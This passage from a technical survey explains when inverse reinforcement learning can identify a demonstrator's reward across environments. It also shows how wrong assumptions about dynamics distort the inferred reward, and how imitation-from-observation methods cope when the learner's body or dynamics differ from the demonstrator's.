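The condition in Cao and colleagues' theorem is hard to check in larger problems. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, with $n$ states and $k$ actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

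$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

For the man and his jammed door, $n = 2$ and the rank is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues found the required rank in all 100 of their randomly generated cases, each with 18 states and five actions. They also found it in two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often the agent moved at random.

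The rank can be misleading. If the door jammed once in a million tries, the rank would still be 3, but the man's behavior would hardly change and the observer would learn almost nothing. Errors in the estimated dynamics can also raise the rank artificially. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from falling below the required rank. For two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this value must be more than 1.8 times the largest error in the estimated transition tables.

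### What the demonstrator can't influence

Observing demonstrators in different environments doesn't always identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to identify it, even up to a constant, if part of the state changes independently of both the agent's actions and the rest of the state.

For example, the duck on the lake may love windy mornings or hate them, but it can't affect the wind. Its liking or dislike changes the value of every action by the same amount, so it never affects what the duck chooses. An observer could watch the duck on a hundred lakes with different winds and still not know whether it likes wind.

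For many predictions this gap is harmless. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where a randomly changing wind pushed them around. Data from four agents, each in a different wind pattern, left the reward undetermined, and adding more agents didn't help. But the recovered reward still led to the best behavior under a wind pattern the observer had not seen. They proved more generally that a reward carries over to a new environment exactly when watching a demonstrator there would add nothing to what the observer already knows about the reward. The gap would matter if someone gave the duck a choice between a windy lake and a calm one.

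Prior knowledge about the form of the reward can also make the reward identifiable when observations alone do not. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity changes in ways it can't control. The matrix from two environments had rank 552 instead of the required 799, but they could recover the reward's weights exactly once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, capital and investment).

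### Environments the observer designs

If two environments can be enough, an observer who is free to choose them should choose informative ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied an observer who can set the dynamics at will. Their demonstrator is strictly optimal and its reward depends only on the state. The procedure has two stages:

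1. The observer pairs up the states and gives the demonstrator two options in each, staying there forever or moving to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two is better. The winners meet in a further round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best state remains. A similar tournament finds the worst.
2. For every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the best state or the worst. Adjusting the odds until the demonstrator is nearly indifferent shows where the state lies between the two.

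Each experiment tests many states at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 21 are enough. They recover the reward up to a constant and a scale, since doubling all the rewards doesn't change how a strict maximizer behaves.

In practice, observers can't send a mouse from one corner of a maze to another at will, but they can move the walls. Amin and Singh describe an agent that always takes the shortest path to a square $x$, sometimes passing a square $y$, so it may value only $x$ or may also value $y$ a little. If observers move the walls so that $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most four, and the agent goes to $y$, it must value $y$ as well.

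They tested this on a 10-by-10 grid with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With an error of 1, the observer could miss the small rewards entirely. The lowest error from a single maze was above 5. After 25 mazes, choosing each new maze to rule out as many remaining candidate rewards as possible reduced the error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random.

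*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* provides guarantees for a soft-optimal demonstrator when the observer can choose only from a fixed set of environments. The method measures how informative an environment is by how much the best policy there would change if the reward changed slightly. Some reward changes don't affect the policy, such as potential shaping and any change to the reward in states the demonstrator can't reach. The observer first goes through the environments in turn, then picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward still uncertain.

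In a test with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes from the start worked as well after 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did after 100. The method often chose mazes in which all the goals were walled off. The demonstrator wandered these mazes at random, which showed that it had no preference among the squares it could reach but gave no information about the goals.

Some environments reveal strictly more about the reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two environments where any reward learned in the first also works in the second, but not the other way round.

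### What these results need from the record

Most of these results apply to an observer who has much more than a log of states.

| Work | Needs recorded actions | Needs known dynamics | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schur | No | No | Policies and dynamics, up to the names of the actions |
| Cao and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Reward, up to a constant |
| Rolland and colleagues | Yes | Yes, or close estimates | Reward up to a constant, or predictions for a new environment |
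| Amin and Singh | Yes | Yes | State-only reward, up to a constant and scale |
| *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Yes | Yes | Reward, as far as the available environments reveal it |

Strictly, the last four need the policy, which observers usually get by recording actions. An observer who designs the environment can often make the actions visible in the states. In Amin and Singh's tournament, the demonstrator either stays or moves to the other state, so a log of positions shows its choice. A log also shows whether the demonstrator takes a gamble, because taking one means leaving its current state.

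The four results about changed environments also assume that the demonstrator knows the dynamics of each environment it acts in. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the observer could watch one expert in an environment that changes over time, provided the expert "adapts to these changes", which requires the expert to notice them.

### Unlocking the door

In the earlier example, a woman entered every room on her floor except one. If the log shows her colleagues entering that room, the door isn't locked to everyone. But they may have keys that she lacks, so the observer can't use their visits to separate her goals from her limits. If the door is locked to everyone, pushing it and walking past it have the same effect. Schur's method would merge the two into a single action, and the observer couldn't tell who had been trying to get in.

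The observer changes the demonstrator's surroundings. One night, someone makes sure the door is unlocked but doesn't tell the demonstrator. A month later, someone tells her it is unlocked.

| Why she stayed out | After the door is secretly unlocked | After someone tells her |
|---|---|---|
| She is avoiding a colleague inside | Stays out | Stays out |
| The door was locked, and she still tries it now and then | Goes in | Goes in |
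| The door was locked, and she has stopped trying | Stays out | Goes in |
| The door was open all year, but she thought it was locked | Stays out | Goes in |

If she goes in during the first month, the door must have been locked before, and she must have kept trying it. She wasn't avoiding the room, and if the door had been open all along, nothing would have changed for her.

If she stays out during that month, the observer can exclude only the second row. Secretly unlocking the door doesn't help exclude the others, because it turns a physical limit into a false belief. A woman who rightly thought the door was locked is now mistaken, but she acts the same because her choices depend on her reward and her internal dynamics, which haven't changed.

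If she goes in once someone has told her, the observer can rule out dislike. Her movements still can't distinguish the last two rows, which differ only in whether the door was locked during the year. The observer could have found that out by trying the handle before unlocking the door.

If she still stays out, neither the lock nor her belief about it was the whole explanation. She probably doesn't want to go in, but she may not have believed the message, the door may be too heavy for her, or she may think she isn't allowed inside.

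The message can change more than her belief. Someone who hears that a room is unlocked may take it as an invitation and go in out of politeness. Propping the door open would give her the same information with less pressure, although she would then see who was inside.

### When nobody notices the change

An observer who assumes that the demonstrator noticed a change can reach a precise but wrong answer. The first-time visitors, for example, value the room at 7.78 and believe that its door is locked. Trying the door takes 1.95 in effort, so one in eight tries. The door is locked at first, and then someone secretly unlocks it. The observer records every action in both periods and knows exactly when the door was locked.

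In the first period, trying the door is worth −1.95 whatever the room is worth, so an observer can't infer the room's value from what visitors do. In the second, an observer who thinks the visitors know about the change takes trying to be worth the room's value minus 1.95. One visitor in eight still tries, so the observer concludes that trying is still worth −1.95 and the room is worth exactly 0. The observer follows the logic of the two-environment theorem and has every action on record, but mistakes the visitors' false belief for a lack of interest in the room.

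Posting a sign that the door is open would expose the mistake, because one visitor in eight would still enter if the room were worth 0, while 99.7% would enter at its true worth of 7.78.

If the same person passes every day, the observer may not need a sign. Someone who tries the door one time in eight has a 95% chance of discovering within 23 passes that it now opens. After that, she will go in nearly every day if she wants to be in the room, but still only one time in eight if she isn't interested. Her first entry would look the same in both cases, so the observer has to watch her later passes. This works only if she still tries the door occasionally. Someone who tries it once in 1,000 passes would need about 3,000 passes for the same chance of finding out.

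An observer who can set the demonstrator's goals can also infer its beliefs, as Reddy and colleagues did. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) considers the ideal case, in which the observer knows the best actions for every possible reward, including rewards for particular transitions. It proves that these actions determine the dynamics behind them in every state with at least two actions. If the demonstrator has false beliefs, these would be the dynamics it believes in.

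### A few recorded actions

Even a few recorded actions can help an observer who otherwise has only states. Schur uses them to identify which action is which. If the states form a connected continuum and the effects of the actions vary continuously across it, labeling the actions in one part of it determines the labels everywhere else. Separate rooms on a floor plan don't form a continuum, so the observer would need labeled actions in each room.

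Labels can also correct the minimum-volume rule. In the 90/20 test, the rule implied that the first canoeist always uses the same stroke. Seeing her use both would refute this. She uses the less common stroke on 10% of trips, so recording her strokes on 29 trips gives a 95% chance of observing both.

A recording of the woman trying to open the locked door is more informative than any number of recorded positions. If she pushes the handle, she probably wants to get in and isn't certain that the door is locked. If she never touches the handle, more recordings won't show why.

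### The observer's own trials

The observer can also learn the true dynamics by trying things out. One push is enough for the door, but the canoe takes longer. In the earlier log, where 70% of trips went left, the preference inferred for the canoeist depended on whether her second stroke led left 50% or 60% of the time. An observer who already knew the effect of the first stroke would need about 100 trips using the second stroke to separate these cases by two standard errors.

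If the dynamics are known and the actions' effects are linearly independent, an observer can recover the policy from a log of states without diverse demonstrators or the minimum-volume rule. The observer still can't determine from the log what the demonstrator believed.

The trials also have to match the demonstrator's limits. An observer with a master key can open every door, so the test should use a copy of the woman's own key card. Strength is harder to copy. An observer who is stronger than the canoeist will move the canoe more with each stroke than she does, so the observer will overestimate her control over it and may then mistake the current's effect for her choice.

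## How wrong does the inferred reward become when the assumed dynamics are wrong?

Observers can seldom run such trials, and many assume that the world works for the demonstrator as it does for them. Suppose a man in a heavy rowing boat wants to know which bank a duck prefers. He lets his boat drift from the jetty many times, and it reaches banks A and B equally often, so he concludes that the wind doesn't favor either bank for the duck. But the duck is light and sits high on the water, and the wind alone would take it to A 999 times in 1,000.

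The passive-dynamics formula gives the size of his mistake. To find how much worse B is than A, he takes the log of the observed odds of A and subtracts the log of the passive odds. Let $p$ be the true passive dynamics and $\bar p$ the ones he assumes. The observed odds are the same either way, so they cancel when we subtract the true answer from his:

$$\text{error} = \log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} - \log\frac{\bar p(A)}{\bar p(B)}.$$

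Here the error is $\log 999 - \log 1 = 6.9$. A longer record wouldn't reduce it, because the observed odds don't appear in the formula.

If the duck lands on B on 10% of mornings, the man concludes that it finds B worse by 2.2. In fact it prefers B by 4.7 and paddles hard against the wind to get there. If the duck is indifferent, the wind decides where it lands, and his inference depends only on the wind:

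| Mornings on which the wind takes an indifferent duck to B | How much worse than A the man thinks B is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The error in the inferred reward has no upper limit, because the log of the odds grows without bound as the true chance of reaching B falls to zero. Moderate mistakes about the wind cause only small errors. If the wind takes the duck to A 60% of the time and the man assumes 50%, his inferred reward is off by only 0.4. The errors are large when he thinks the demonstrator avoided a place that it could hardly have reached.

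Small errors can also add up. Suppose the lake has six banks and five jetties, and from each jetty the duck can reach only two neighboring banks. To compare the first bank with the last, the man must add five differences. If he gets the odds wrong by a factor of four at every jetty, always in the same direction, the total error is $5 \log 4$, which is again 6.9.

### An overlooked limit

The observer may also overlook a limit on how often the demonstrator can do something. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out a case that fits a commuter choosing between cycling and taking the bus. Cycling is worth 2 more to her than taking the bus, and she chooses soft-optimally with $\lambda = 1$, so without a limit she would cycle on 88% of days. But she may use the bicycle rack on at most 75% of days on average,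 so she cycles on 75%.

An observer who doesn't know about the rule takes the log of the odds and concludes that cycling is worth only $\log 3 = 1.1$ more to her. If the office then builds a bigger rack, the observer will expect no change, but she will cycle on 88% of days. Even an observer who knows about the rule couldn't work out the true figure, because the rule limits her to 75% of days and any preference of 1.1 or more produces the same record.

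### Rewards that agree in one world and disagree in another

An observer who is wrong about the dynamics can infer the wrong reward even when actions are recorded. One reason is that the reward may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. The demonstrator chooses by the average reward over the possible outcomes, so raising the reward for one outcome and lowering it for another changes no choice if the average stays the same. If an outcome has probability zero, its reward can take any value.

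Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, give an example on a grid whose edges wrap around. The demonstrator can press up, down, left or right, but the ground is slippery. Pressing right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each a third of the time, and the other directions work in the same way. These two rewards, with values chosen to fit their description, are indistinguishable there:

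| Move | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, pressing right earns 1 on average under the first reward and $(-1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1$ under the second. Pressing left earns −1 under both, and pressing up or down earns 0, so a demonstrator would behave the same with either reward. On firm ground, where every move is straight, the second reward is the opposite of the first. A learner that used the second reward there when the first was correct would keep going left instead of right.

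### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

To measure how wrong an inferred reward is, we need a distance between rewards. Subtracting their values doesn't work. Doubling a reward changes its values a lot but doesn't change how policies rank. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action differ very little, but the first encourages the action and the second discourages it.

Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which they calculate in three steps:

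1. Take all the rewards that differ from the given one only by potential shaping or by shifting reward between outcomes without changing the average. Pick the one whose values have the smallest sum of squares, and call it $c(R)$.
2. Divide $c(R)$ by its length, so that the overall scale doesn't matter.
3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the distance between the two results.

$$d(R_1,R_2) = \frac12 \left\lVert \frac{c(R_1)}{\lVert c(R_1)\rVert} - \frac{c(R_2)}{\lVert c(R_2)\rVert} \right\rVert$$

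The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. It depends on the dynamics. For the two rewards in the table, it is 0 on slippery ground and 1 on firm ground.

The distance also limits how much true reward a learner can lose by switching to a policy that the inferred reward rates at least as highly as its current one. As a share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the true reward, this loss is at most a constant times the distance. The worst-case loss has a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some such switch would lose a large share of that gap.

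### What a small mistake can do

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, began by requiring the inferred reward to have exactly the same best policies as the true one. They proved that an observer who knows the demonstrator's policy but assumes the wrong transition probabilities can't be sure of meeting this strict standard under any of the usual models of choice, including the soft-optimal one. But they expected the best policies to be similar if the assumed dynamics were nearly right. In practice, knowing the demonstrator's policy usually requires recorded actions.

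Skalse and Abate's later work with STARC showed that, however small the mistake in the dynamics, the observer can't guarantee that the distance between the inferred and true rewards stays below 0.5. They describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal, but by their own formula a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and a right angle would give 0.71. A reward 60 degrees off could still mislead a learner badly.

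A wrong discount factor has the same effect. A wrong $\lambda$ only changes the scale of the inferred reward, so the observer still ranks policies correctly.

Even an observer who assumes the right dynamics can go wrong by using the inferred reward in an environment with different dynamics. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that for a soft-optimal demonstrator, all the rewards that fit the behaviour are at distance 0 from one another under the original dynamics. Under any other dynamics, even those that differ in only one state, the greatest distance between these rewards is 1, the largest possible.

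Even a tiny change in the dynamics can matter a lot. Suppose that in the demonstrator's machine, pulling a lever sends a ball left or right with equal probability. The demonstrator gets a reward of $X$ if the ball goes left and $-X$ if it goes right. Pulling is worth 0 on average for every $X$, so the demonstrator would behave the same whether $X$ were 1,000 or −1,000. In a second machine, the ball goes left 51% of the time, so pulling is worth $0.02X$ on average. A learner using this machine should always pull if $X$ is 1,000, since each pull is then worth 20 on average, but never if $X$ is −1,000.

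The example needs enormous rewards that cancel almost exactly. If the observer knows that $X$ lies between −10 and 10, the lever in the second machine is worth between −0.2 and 0.2, and halving the difference between the machines halves this range. The theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so they don't show that real inferences usually fail this badly.

Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out some rewards in advance might weaken their negative results, but the observer must then be sure that the true reward was not ruled out. The restriction may also make the problem uninteresting. In their example, an observer who knows that only one move in the environment carries any reward can safely assume the wrong discount factor, but only because the discount factor then doesn't affect which policy is best.

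### How much performance a learner loses

A learner that wants to do well may not need an accurate reward. If it follows a fixed policy, a small change in the dynamics can change its total reward only so much. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest size of a reward for one step, and let $\Delta$ be the greatest total difference between the old and new outcome probabilities of any action. The total reward then changes by at most

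$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta.$$

A shift from 50% to 51% makes $\Delta = 0.02$, because one outcome gains 0.01 and the other loses 0.01. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 1.8, while total rewards can range from −10 to 10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is 198 and total rewards can range from −100 to 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A small error in the dynamics repeats at every step, so it matters more to an agent that looks further ahead.

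In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved a tight upper bound on the performance a learner loses when its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's. Their learner uses maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for soft-optimal demonstrators, to find a policy that visits states as often as the demonstrator did. When the reward depends only on the state, this matching doesn't require recorded actions. They also describe problems with instead learning a reward under the demonstrator's dynamics and then planning with it under the learner's.

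Their remedy is to make the learner cautious by having it plan as if an opponent sometimes took over and chose the worst action. A single number sets how often this happens. Suppose a robot can walk five steps along the edge of a pond or take a detour. The detour carries a penalty of 2, and falling in carries a penalty of 10. If the robot assumes that an opponent controls 10% of its steps and would push it in, it expects to stay dry along the edge only 59% of the time. The expected penalty is 4.1, so it takes the detour. If it assumes the opponent controls 2% of its steps, the expected penalty is 1.0, and it walks along the edge.

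Viano and colleagues also prove a bound on this method's performance loss and show where it improves on the standard one. They tested it in small environments that match the theory, then extended it to continuous control, where they report that it was also effective. They found that setting the opponent's influence too high has different effects from setting it too low. Planning against an opponent is a sensible precaution for a learner that doesn't know exactly how its dynamics differ from the demonstrator's, but it doesn't correct a mistaken view of the demonstrator's goals, because the caution applies to the learner's actions.

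### Learning a reward that transfers

Ideally, a learner that must act under new dynamics would have a reward that works under all of them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for soft-optimal demonstrators, a reward works under all dynamics close to the original and at every level of the safety limits only if the observer has recovered the demonstrator's reward up to a constant. This holds however narrowly we define "close". A reward can still transfer to one particular environment without meeting this condition, as it did for the simulated agents in the wind.

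They also give a test for whether knowing the form of the reward is enough to identify it. The observer must have recorded actions and the right dynamics, and must know that the reward is a weighted sum of certain features. The weights are then identifiable if no combination of the features equals a change that potential shaping or the constraints could produce. The example of the man in the hall and the room passes this test if the observer knows that his reward depends only on the state and that the hall is worth 0.

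The best-known attempt to learn transferable rewards is the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning of Fu and colleagues, which trains two models against each other. One is a policy that imitates the demonstrator. The other is a classifier that tries to tell the demonstrator's moves from the imitator's, and it scores each move by

$$f(s,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. $h$ is meant to absorb any shaping, so that $g$ contains only the state-only reward. After training, the learner keeps $g$ and discards $h$. The classifier also compares the score with how likely the imitator was to take the recorded action, so the demonstrations must include actions even though the reward depends only on the state.

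The method needs a condition on the dynamics, which we can derive for a deterministic environment. If two state-only rewards fit the same behavior, they differ by potential shaping, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Neither reward depends on the action, so this difference can't either, and $\Phi$ must have the same value in every state the demonstrator could reach from $s$ in one step. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if some state can lead to both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If all states are linked, $\Phi$ is constant and the behavior determines the reward up to a constant.

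A walker on a chessboard who must move one square up, down, left or right at every step doesn't meet this condition. Black squares lead only to white ones and white only to black, so no black square is linked to a white one. The walker might get an extra reward of 5 on every black square without changing its behavior, because every route alternates between the colors. If the rules changed to allow standing still, the walker might stay on a black square forever.

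When outcomes depend on chance, links aren't enough, because states can be linked even if all the demonstrator's actions have the same effects.

Fu and colleagues trained a simulated point to cross a maze, then moved the opening in the wall to the other side. They also trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, then disabled two of its legs. In the maze, relearning with the state-only reward worked almost as well as relearning with the true reward. For the robot, it worked clearly less well but was still useful. Rewards that could also depend on the action failed in both tests.

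Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, repeat a criticism later made of adversarial methods in general. The classifier depends heavily on the imitator's policy and the current dynamics, so it typically can't serve as a reward in new tasks. Training can also be unstable. Their method uses no classifier and instead alternates between improving a policy under the current reward and adjusting the reward to make the demonstrator's recorded actions more likely. In simulated robot tasks, agents trained in a new environment did better with these rewards than with rewards from earlier methods.

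Zeng and colleagues recommend state-only rewards for transfer because they are "insensitive" to changes in the dynamics, but this holds only if the reward is right to begin with. In the rowing boat example, the man could describe the duck's preference entirely by where it lands and still be wrong by 6.9.

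## What should a learner do when it cannot move as the demonstrator did?

A learner that only has to perform a task may not need the demonstrator's reward. It can copy the recorded behavior instead (imitation learning). But if its body or surroundings differ from the demonstrator's, it may be unable to make some of the recorded moves, and then it needs a rule for what counts as doing the same thing.

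### Matching the demonstrator's steps

The best-known way to imitate a record without actions is generative adversarial imitation from observation, or GAIfO, which Torabi, Warnell and Stone introduced in 2018. It tries to give the learner's steps (pairs of successive states) the same distribution as the demonstrator's. Let $\rho_E(s,s')$ be the share of the demonstrator's steps that lead from $s$ to $s'$, and $\rho_L(s,s')$ the same share for the learner. Training repeats four stages:

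1. The learner acts in its own environment and stores the steps it makes.
2. A classifier trains on steps from both agents and estimates $c(s,s')$, the probability that a step came from the demonstrator.
3. Each of the learner's steps earns a reward of $-\log(1 - c(s,s'))$.
4. The learner adjusts its policy to earn more of this reward.

With equal numbers of steps from both agents, the best possible classifier gives

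$$c(s,s') = \frac{\rho_E(s,s')}{\rho_E(s,s') + \rho_L(s,s')},$$

which Burnwal and colleagues set out for the version with recorded actions. If a step makes up 2% of the demonstrator's steps and 1% of the learner's, then $c$ is 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. If the shares are 1% and 3%, the reward is only 0.29. The learner therefore makes the first step more often and the second less often. Once the shares agree everywhere, every step earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ and there is nothing left to improve.

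The learner doesn't need the demonstrator's actions because it finds its own. If the two agents have the same dynamics, the learner can in principle match the demonstrator's recorded states exactly.

### When no action produces the step

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2022), in *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, explain how this can fail. Their demonstrator crosses a grid from corner to corner in diagonal steps, but the learner can move only up, down, left or right, so a good classifier separates their steps perfectly. Then $c$ and the reward are both 0 for every step the learner makes, whether it leads toward the far corner or away from it.

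GAIfO minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of steps. This measure is 0 if the distributions are equal and 0.69 if they have nothing in common, however close or far apart they are. Suppose the demonstrator makes two diagonal steps, and compare two paths that the learner could take from the same corner:

| Learner's path | Divergence between the steps | Divergence between the visited states |
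|---|---|---|
| Right, up, right, up | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Right four times | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The first path passes through all three of the demonstrator's squares and ends in the right place. The second shares only the starting square. The two paths score the same when we compare steps, but the first scores better when we compare states.

Most mismatches are less extreme. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, tested GAIfO in simulations where the learner had half the demonstrator's gravity. The score of a four-legged body called Ant fell from 3,452 to 594, but a two-legged walker's score fell only from 3,122 to 2,995. So transition matching can still work after some changes in the dynamics, but it isn't obvious beforehand which ones.

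### Matching states instead

Burnwal and colleagues report that methods for demonstrators with different dynamics generally match how much time the demonstrator spends in each state, not its steps from one state to the next. This is easier, but it ignores the order and speed of the demonstrator's movements. For example, a guard who walks around a building 100 times a night and one who walks around it 10 times spend the same share of the night on each side. If the states include position but not speed, matching them cannot distinguish the two guards.

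*State Alignment-based Imitation Learning* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2019) addresses this problem by combining two signals. A network trained on the demonstrations predicts the next state, and an inverse dynamics model trained on the learner's own movements picks the action that should lead there. The first signal is a penalty that keeps the learner's policy close to that action. The second rewards the learner for visiting the same states as the demonstrator overall, which draws it back if it strays.

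The second signal uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that one distribution would have to move to become the other. If the demonstrator always stops on a mark and the learner always stops three meters short, the distance is 3. If the learner improves to one meter short, the distance falls to 1, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at 0.69.

Liu, Ling and colleagues trained modified versions of Ant to imitate the standard one. With doubled density, their method scored 5,608, compared with 551 for a learner that copied the demonstrator's recorded actions. With shortened front legs, the scores were 3,306 and 1,042. But with a tenth of the density, copying did better, scoring 4,937 against 4,335.

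In another test, Ant had to cross a maze using demonstrations from a simulated point that slid through it. The two bodies shared only a position on the floor, so the method predicted just the next position and used the inverse dynamics model to work out how to move the legs. Ant reached the other side in 80% of attempts.

### Imitating the learner's own best attempts

Gangwani and Peng avoid comparing the learner's steps with impossible ones. Their learner imitates a small collection of its own past attempts, which it could certainly make because it made them. The method works as follows:

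1. The learner tries things out and stores its states and actions.
2. A second network, the critic, scores each attempt by how close its states are to the demonstrator's in Wasserstein distance.
3. The five best attempts stay in the collection, and better ones replace them as training goes on.
4. The learner imitates this collection with the adversarial inverse reinforcement learning of Fu and colleagues. That method needs actions, which are available because the attempts are the learner's own.

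The argument for the substitution is a bound. Let $f$ be the score that the classifier in the fourth step gives to each state and action, and suppose it can't change faster than a rate $L$. If $\rho^*$ is the distribution of the demonstrator's states and actions and $\tilde\rho$ that of the stored attempts, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde\rho}[f] - L\,W(\rho^*,\tilde\rho),$$

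where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance. Nobody can compute the left side without the demonstrator's actions. If the attempts average 5, $L$ is 1 and the distance is 2, the left side must be at least 3. The algorithm follows this bound only loosely, since it can measure the distance between states but not between actions.

Gangwani and Peng gave the learner a single demonstration of 1,000 states. These are the average scores over eight runs:

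| Simulated body | GAIfO, same gravity | GAIfO, half gravity | Imitating own attempts, same gravity | Imitating own attempts, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

The new method lost less on three of the four bodies, though it still lost half its score on Ant. Gangwani and Peng also ran two methods that received the demonstrator's actions, and these generally did worse than their own method, which did not receive them. The same action has a different effect when gravity changes. Recorded actions are valuable evidence about what a demonstrator wanted, but a learner with a different body may not be able to use them.

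### An advisor for each recorded state

The 2022 method of Gangwani and colleagues trains a policy called the advisor in the learner's environment. At each state in the record, the advisor chooses the action that brings the learner as close as possible to the demonstrator's next state. On the grid, moving up or right from a diagonal square leaves the learner one move from the demonstrator's next square, while moving down or left leaves it three moves away. The learner then imitates the advisor. Because the two have the same dynamics, the classifier can again give useful rewards.

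Gangwani and colleagues measure how near a step is to the demonstrator's by training a network on the demonstrator's steps to reproduce the output of another network, whose weights are random and fixed. The trained network reproduces the output well for steps like those it trained on and worse for others, so its error gives a score that falls smoothly from 1 toward 0 as the error grows. The log of the probability that the demonstrator would make the same step is also a natural measure, but it is minus infinity for any step the demonstrator never makes. Every action available to the learner could then be infinitely bad, which is the original problem again.

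The advisor is not enough by itself because it considers only one step from recorded states and has no training in how to return once it leaves the path. The learner also trains to get back to recorded states, and does much better. In nine tests with doubled mass, doubled joint friction or halved gravity, it earned between 50% and 84% of the demonstrator's score, compared with 7% to 66% for the advisor alone.

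These percentages compare a learner and a demonstrator under different dynamics, so a walker that weighs twice as much may be unable to reach 100% however well it imitates. Neither the method nor the alternatives made much progress with Ant in low gravity or with a heavy humanoid.

### Ignoring demonstrations the learner can't follow

If a demonstration is far beyond the learner's abilities, following it as closely as possible can be worse than ignoring it. *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics* (Cao, Hao and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot arm that puts a book on a partly filled shelf. An arm with seven working joints can reach over or around the other books, but an arm with three can only reach over them and may knock them down if it tries to follow the route around them.

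Their method first trains a policy, in the learner's environment, to follow each demonstration as closely as it can. Let $d$ be the total distance between its states and the recorded ones, with later distances counting for less, and let $d_{\min}$ be the smallest such total for any demonstration. With their usual settings, the weight of a demonstration is

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d - d_{\min}}{\sigma}\right),$$

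where $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls. The learner then imitates the demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

In the shelf experiment, five demonstrations came from the three-joint arm and 43 from the seven-joint arm. Suppose $\sigma = 1$ and, using invented distances, $d$ is 0.2 for each of the five and 3 for each of the others. The weights are then 1 and 0.06, and the five followable demonstrations supply 66% of the training data instead of 10%. On the real arm, the weighted method succeeded significantly more often than the comparison methods.

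Cao, Hao and colleagues also tested their weighting method on four simulated bodies. On the walker, weighting raised the score from 261 to 3,144. The state alignment method of Liu, Ling and colleagues scored 19 there, and on all four bodies it did worse than a method that followed the states less strictly. Cao, Hao and colleagues had deliberately taken over 90% of the demonstrations from bodies very unlike the learner's, so a method that followed them strictly was bound to go wrong. Their own method also outscored an earlier way of estimating feasibility on all four bodies, but the difference was statistically significant on only two.

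Ignoring a demonstration also discards what it reveals about the demonstrator's goals. In the museum with a gallery at the top of a staircase, a wheeled robot can't follow visitors up the stairs, so it would give their paths almost no weight and imitate those who stay downstairs. It would have no reason to look for a lift, even if most visitors had come for the gallery. Cao, Hao and colleagues assume that the demonstrations worth following are enough to learn the best policy, which would be false here. They also leave open what a learner should do when it is more capable than the demonstrator. If a robot that could climb stairs quickly copied a visitor who needed ten minutes, it could take ten minutes too.

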